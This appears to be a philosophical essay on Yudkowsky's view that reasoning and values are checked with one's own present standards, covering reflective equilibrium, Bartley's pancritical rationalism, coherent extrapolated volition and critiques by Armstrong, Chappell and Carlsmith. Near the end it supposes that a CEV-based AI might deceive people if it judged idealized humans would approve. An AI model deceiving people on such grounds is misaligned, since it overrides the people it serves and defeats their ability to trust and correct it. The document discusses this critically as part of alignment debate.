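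In another case, psychologists showed people figures like these: of 664 patients who received a treatment, 581 were cured, and of 328 who did not, 287 were cured. Both rates are 87.5%, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. Many people nevertheless concluded that it did, because so many of the treated patients had recovered. Stich and Nisbett's objection requires both that people use such rules and that they would endorse them on reflection, and they concede that they have less evidence for the second claim.

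They also anticipate that a defender of Goodman could say a rule is in stable equilibrium only if it would survive careful comparison with a person's other rules and beliefs, which is roughly what wide equilibrium demands. The gambler's fallacy would probably fail this test. Suppose one gambler has watched a fair die for an hour without seeing a six, and another has just arrived. By the gambler's rule, the first should think a six is almost certain on the next throw, while the second should not. But they are waiting for the same throw, and both would probably agree that past throws don't affect it.

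This reply works only if the gambler's other beliefs are good enough to expose the error. Someone whose beliefs all supported the fallacy would still count as justified. Stich later rejected reflective equilibrium altogether as a test of good reasoning.

Yudkowsky avoids the objection in its original form, because he never claims that equilibrium justifies a rule. He would ask how well the gambler's rule has worked. In 6,000 throws of a fair die, about 970 will follow at least ten throws in a row without a six, since (5/6)¹⁰ is about 0.16. Roughly 160 of those 970 will be sixes, the same one-in-six rate as for all throws. A gambler who kept count would see that a long run without a six did not make a six more likely.

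However, this check only works for someone who can read a record correctly, and the people who misjudged the treatment had all the figures. A gambler could also apply the gambler's fallacy to its own record and conclude that, after failing for so long, the rule must be due for a success, which is how the counter-inductor reasons. Yudkowsky can hope that other parts of the gambler's mind will catch the mistake, but he then depends on those parts being sound, as the defender of wide equilibrium does.

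### Keeping every position open to criticism

Bartley, a student of the philosopher Karl Popper, began with a problem about rationalism. Rationalists ask people to support their beliefs with reasons, but they seem unable to support that demand without already accepting it. A religious believer can then say that rationalism is a commitment like any other. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), Bartley answered that rationalists should stop trying to justify their positions and should keep all of them open to criticism, including this position itself. Chris Hibbert, in *All of Chris_Hibbert's Comments + Replies*, recalls approvingly that Bartley went on to attack his own view from every direction he could think of.

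Kelly (2011), in *A Pancritical Paradox?*, argues that logic can be open to criticism even if it is impossible to revise. This is a reply to the problem that every criticism uses logic, which makes it hard to see how logic itself could be criticized. On this reading, pancritical rationalists promise to listen to any argument against a rule, but not that they could do without the rule.

Bartley and Yudkowsky agree that nothing is exempt from examination, but they disagree about justification. *Pancritical rationalism*, a summary of a paper comparing Bartley with Popper, describes Bartley's theory as rejecting criticism based on justification, and judges the theory inferior to Popper's. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky insists that everything needs justification and accepts that some justifications will go in loops. He also relies on induction, which Popper thought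 science could do without.

Yudkowsky and the pancritical rationalists may differ less in practice. *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?* (2009) argues that someone in Popper's tradition may accept that certain procedures track the truth, even if they cannot justify accepting this. Yudkowsky looks for such procedures when he demands a causal account of how a belief came to match the world.

Hibbert, a reader, first made the comparison when he welcomed Yudkowsky's earlier essay as showing that "Bayesian reasoning bottoms out in Pan-Critical Rationalism". After reading the nine points, he narrowed his claim to the two views sharing one trick, using all the tools at one's disposal to evaluate one's own foundations. Bartley had used this trick to improve Popper's theory of knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky would keep it and replace the rest of the theory.

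Hibbert wanted this trick to be the unchangeable foundation for everything else, and he thought it more fundamental than any guideline on when to use induction or Occam's Razor. He was unsure, though, whether programmers should fix it permanently in an AI's code. The software would be simpler if no part of it followed special principles, but an AI might reason its way to a worse rule for deciding which tools to trust. A fixed rule might then be its only way to recover.

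Making the rule unchangeable would be awkward for both philosophies. Under Kelly's distinction, a program could criticise a rule it could not change, but it could not act on the criticism even if it were correct. The rule might also protect less than Hibbert hoped, because it only requires the program to use whatever tools are available. A program that had deleted its induction module could follow the rule and still learn nothing from its log about whether the deletion was a mistake.

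## Applying the method to values, and coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky extended his method to morality in *The Meaning of Right*, published on 29 July 2008, nineteen days after the nine points. Moral reasons lead to a regress much like the one for induction. Suppose a train is heading for a child on the tracks, and pressing a button would pull a string that flips a switch that stops the train. We should press the button because it pulls the string, and so on until the reason is that it saves the child's life. We can then ask why the child should live. Someone might answer that she could become a great scientist, but then we can ask why that would be good. If they appeal to a rule that every child should live, we can ask why we should accept the rule.

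Yudkowsky once thought it plausible that all our moral beliefs were as mistaken as the old belief that slavery was acceptable. He later noticed that a person who knew nothing about right and wrong would have no reason to reject the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". Anyone who rejects it is already using some moral standard. He advises people to keep using that standard, including when they examine the standard itself.

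### Using an intuition and mentioning it

In Yudkowsky's view, people judge each moral intuition with the whole of their present morality, just as they judge a rule of reasoning with everything they currently believe. There is "no general principle to trust your moral intuitions" or to do what evolution programmed you to do. A person can describe one of her intuitions, weigh it against her other values and reject it. Yudkowsky calls this a loop because her sense of what counts as a good argument is also part of her morality.

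Yudkowsky's example is a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and calls this his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that the man has only mentioned an intuition. To use one, he would have to argue about the marriage itself. Someone who says that the marriage hurts nobody if both people consent is doing this. That argument also depends on an intuition, but the speaker doesn't add that he has it and that everyone must obey intuitions. Yudkowsky thinks few people have good reason to mention their intuitions, apart from those who study how moral judgment works in order to build an AI.

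This removes a bad argument, but the man may keep his view. He could stop talking about his disgust and say that the races ought to stay apart, in which case he would be using the intuition. His opponents would then have to ask whom the marriage harms and hope the rest of his morality supports them.

### The pill

Yudkowsky says that altering our minds would not change what is right, even though we use our minds to judge right and wrong. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he says, killing would still be wrong.

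Yudkowsky takes "right" to stand for an enormous calculation that covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. The calculation includes the arguments that would persuade us if we heard them, so our present values only approximate its result. Nobody could write the calculation out in full. He compares rightness to the remainder when we divide a number by five. For seventeen apples the remainder is two, and anyone who says "three" is mistaken, even though the apples carry no label with a "2" on it.

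A two-place function R(person, act) would look up a person's current values and apply them to the act, so the pill would change its answer. A one-place function R(act) has one set of values built in, and Yudkowsky uses "right" in this sense. The pill can't make killing right, just as a pill that made him miscount couldn't change the remainder of seventeen. He might kill people after taking it, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

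His altered self might examine its desire to kill and approve of it, much as the counter-inductor approves of its own rule. Yudkowsky accepts that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind, and that none would persuade an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. He is more hopeful about humans, because they share so much psychology. If three people find a pie, it will occur to each of them to divide it into thirds. If one is a psychopath who demands all of it, his demand is still unfair.

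### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky had dealt with a practical version of this problem four years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is about what a very powerful AI should do for humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

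Fred might also lack self-knowledge. Suppose he decides to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

Such predictions become less reliable as the imagined Fred becomes less like the real one. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self, and "spread" for how unpredictable the volition is. He uses "muddle" for how much a volition contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. He advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.

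### A procedure that may replace itself

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want with more knowledge, more thought and better self-understanding, and act on those wishes where they agree. Two clauses in Yudkowsky's definition make the method apply to itself.

"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means the AI should count only the desires people would want it to count. Before working out Fred's volition, for example, the AI should determine whether Fred wants his hatred of Steve included. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

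The programmers write an initial procedure for predicting what people would want, including how they would influence one another. The procedure then looks for agreement, which need not mean a majority. A weak, muddled preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%. Preventing something takes less agreement than making something specific happen. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI calls a programmer or shuts down safely instead of guessing.

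Otherwise, the procedure determines what procedure people would want in its place, or more generally what code humanity would want to run. It is then replaced by the result, which might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution or a legislature. If people would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated volitions at all, the system shuts itself down. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules on agreement while writing the paper. If changing a rule required compromise, people would have to compromise even on whether to drop that requirement.

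Yudkowsky argues that the programmers cannot leave the initial procedure blank for humanity to fill in, because one cannot bootstrap "from a vacuum". Asking what humanity wants already requires a definite way of getting an answer, and it has to work well enough to handle very hard questions. He imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads Fred's wishes from the waving leaves. Someone could call this extrapolating Fred's volition, but Fred would object. The programmers therefore have to start with a reasonable procedure, but they don't have to get everything right, because the procedure can correct their mistakes.

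CEV and *My Kind of Reflection* both start from present standards and allow them to be revised using those same standards. In the post, a person examines his mind using that mind as it is. CEV consults idealized versions of us, the people we would become with more knowledge and thought. It also covers billions of people instead of one, and it makes the AI's actions depend on their agreement. Yudkowsky later listed the reflective equilibrium of Rawls and Goodman among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right, along with theories that define a person's good as what an ideally informed adviser would want for them.

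### Not for a first AI

Yudkowsky later came to think that nobody should try CEV with the first advanced AI they build. The Arbital entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks, because a CEV system would have an open-ended mission and a goal that refers back to itself. Even "know more" is hard to define without relying on values, so programmers might first need an AI that can learn what people mean by such phrases. People would agree in advance on CEV as the next step.

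A note that Yudkowsky added to the entry in 2023 describes a further danger, which Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if the talks fail, a lottery makes one of them dictator. One per cent of them want to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% would each create a future worth +1 to everybody, while the hell is worth −100 to its victims. For an ordinary person, the expected value of failed talks is

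0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, so the 99% would be better off giving up the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might miss such a problem, possibly including himself, could not reliably implement CEV. The bargaining rule was only one suggestion for implementing it, but the example shows how much harm a reasonable-looking first procedure could do before anyone could revise it.

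### Different endpoints, and bad ones

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky concedes that different starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each consistent and best by its own criterion. An AI could compare these endpoints and look for one that stood out. If none did, his answer was "okay. Whatever", provided humanity ended up somewhere good to live. He is stricter about reasoning, and would not say "whatever" about a mind that ended up as a consistent counter-inductor.

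Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI safety, argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that the endpoint may be bad as well as different. A process of moral reflection stops when the resulting morality no longer wants to change. That condition doesn't refer to the starting values, so a process that has gone wrong can also meet it. Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile the preservation of cultures with individual freedom. Dropping one of the two would be much easier, and a dropped value is unlikely to return.

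Small errors can therefore add up. If each round of reflection has a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently losing a particular value, the chance that the value survives a thousand rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

One of Armstrong's remedies is to stay close to the starting point. Yudkowsky had considered something similar, a "Last Judge" who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he worried about letting people of the past veto the future. He thought if Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might have rejected a real improvement for the same reason as the man who mentioned his disgust.

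As another safeguard, a reader of Armstrong's post suggested forbidding any change that makes a morality simpler. Someone else pointed out that replacing separate rules for each race with one rule for everybody would be such a change. We need moral judgment to tell whether a change loses a value or corrects a prejudice, and the only moral judgment we have is the one we are examining.

### Right by definition

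The philosopher Richard Chappell objects to Yudkowsky's account of the word "right". If the word gets its meaning from the speaker's own fundamental values, then speakers can know without investigation that those values are right. Chappell finds this implausible, because people can sensibly doubt whether even their deepest values are correct. The account also seems to rule out some real disagreements. Suppose Bob opposes abortion and Jane supports it, and neither would change their mind whatever they learned. On Yudkowsky's account, Chappell argues, they would be talking past each other, like two people arguing over "I am tall" when each means himself.

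Yudkowsky replies in part that nobody knows their own values completely. Bob and Jane may both be wrong about what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Chappell accepts that the theory allows this kind of mistake, but the theory still doesn't allow anyone to be wrong about whether their fundamental values are right.

Yudkowsky says that asking why the whole calculation is right is like asking why 4 = 4, because "right" and the calculation are two names for the same thing. The question seems meaningful only because we can't see the calculation written out. This answer is consistent, but it leaves values less open to question than induction. Yudkowsky could describe a future that would make him question induction, and arguments that would make him give up any particular value, but nothing that would show the whole calculation to be wrong.

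### Which idealized self?

Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, doubts that idealization leads to a single answer even for one person. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't understand, and says creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The example leaves open whether the being has seen something precious or gone wrong.

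An altruist might learn that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, even though it contains no falsehoods. Full information seems to require reading it. She could decide by her present preferences, but that treats them as beyond error. To ask what her idealized self would prefer, she first has to know whether that self has read the novel. An egoist produced by reading it would probably approve of having read it, so self-approval can't determine whether she should read it either. This is a problem for "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", since people's wishes about the method depend on which version of them the AI consults.

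Yudkowsky can partly reply with his remark about the vacuum, because he never claimed that the first procedure would be uniquely correct. Arbital adds that the AI should leave matters alone where people's extrapolated wishes disagree. For example, it should save people from a paperclip-making AI but let them choose their own pizza toppings. If a procedure found no agreement even about being turned into paperclips, the programmers should suspect the procedure. Carlsmith also expects some agreement among the plausible versions of himself, since hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks. But he concludes that where they differ, he has to choose for himself instead of trying to discover what he already values.

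Some of these doubts also appear in recent work on AI. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticizes the idea that CEV is something "true and deep" that already exists for people to find. This criticism is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2004 that a grand unifying moral theory was quite unlikely and that people would have to find the answer by making the decision. But he does give the wishes of imagined future people authority over what real people say now. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own proposal to design AI that helps people flourish, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

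### Whether values are worse placed than beliefs

The program that reviewed its induction module could compare its forecasts with a log of deliveries. For values, the nearest equivalent to that log is Fred's disappointment on opening box A, and Yudkowsky treats predictable regret as a sign that a decision doesn't match someone's volition. But regret depends on the mind that feels it, so someone who took the pill and then killed people might look back with satisfaction. By contrast, an engineer who altered the program to expect every delivery on time would not change when the vans arrived.

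Natural selection also gives us less reason to trust our values than our reasoning, because it favoured whatever motives spread genes, whether or not those motives were good. Yudkowsky agrees that evolution can't generally be trusted to produce good values.

In *Why Should Ethical Anti-Realists Do Ethics?*, Carlsmith compares moral inquiry without moral facts to making a map with no territory. If the correct values are whatever we would end up with, then "maximize bricks!" would be correct if our inquiry settled on it. Scientists prefer simple theories because they expect them to be better guides to the truth, so he also asks why anyone should prefer simple moral principles if there are no moral facts.

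Arbital compares moral disagreement to a dispute between two scientists over the mass of the electron. One says 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other says 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would want an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both might accept an AI that used probability theory and a preference for simplicity to find the answer. Similarly, people who disagree about morality might all accept CEV. The comparison explains why people with different moral views might agree on a method, but the scientists can also expect measurements of electrons to show which of them is right. Arbital grants that two people's extrapolated volitions may still differ.

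In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky replies that we should not want an outside standard for values. If a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, we would still have to decide whether to obey it, and he thinks we would have no moral reason to. People who doubt that humans are good are using human values to judge them. This is a strong reason not to regret lacking an outside standard, but it doesn't give us another way to catch mistakes.

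Carlsmith is closer to Yudkowsky in *On attunement* (2024), where he answers C. S. Lewis's argument that people could not trust their reasoning if it were a purely natural process. Carlsmith replies that physical processes can follow the laws of reason, as a machine that adds with marbles does, and that we can use reason to learn that parts of our brains work this way. Learning this already requires us to reason, a point he connects with Yudkowsky's phrase "created already in motion". He thinks people can live by their values in the same way, without waiting for a complete theory of them. But anyone can check the marble machine's sums, and he offers no similar check for values.

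*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, uses this difference to propose limits on what an AI may do. People can already test an AI's accuracy and competence against the world, but they cannot test the output of CEV that way. The paper would therefore require accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness whatever people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be. An AI under these limits would not deceive people, as a CEV system might if it concluded that idealized humans would approve of a kindly deception. The limits would give some protection against the bad endpoints that Armstrong describes. They would also exempt honesty from revision, although Yudkowsky refused to exempt even induction.
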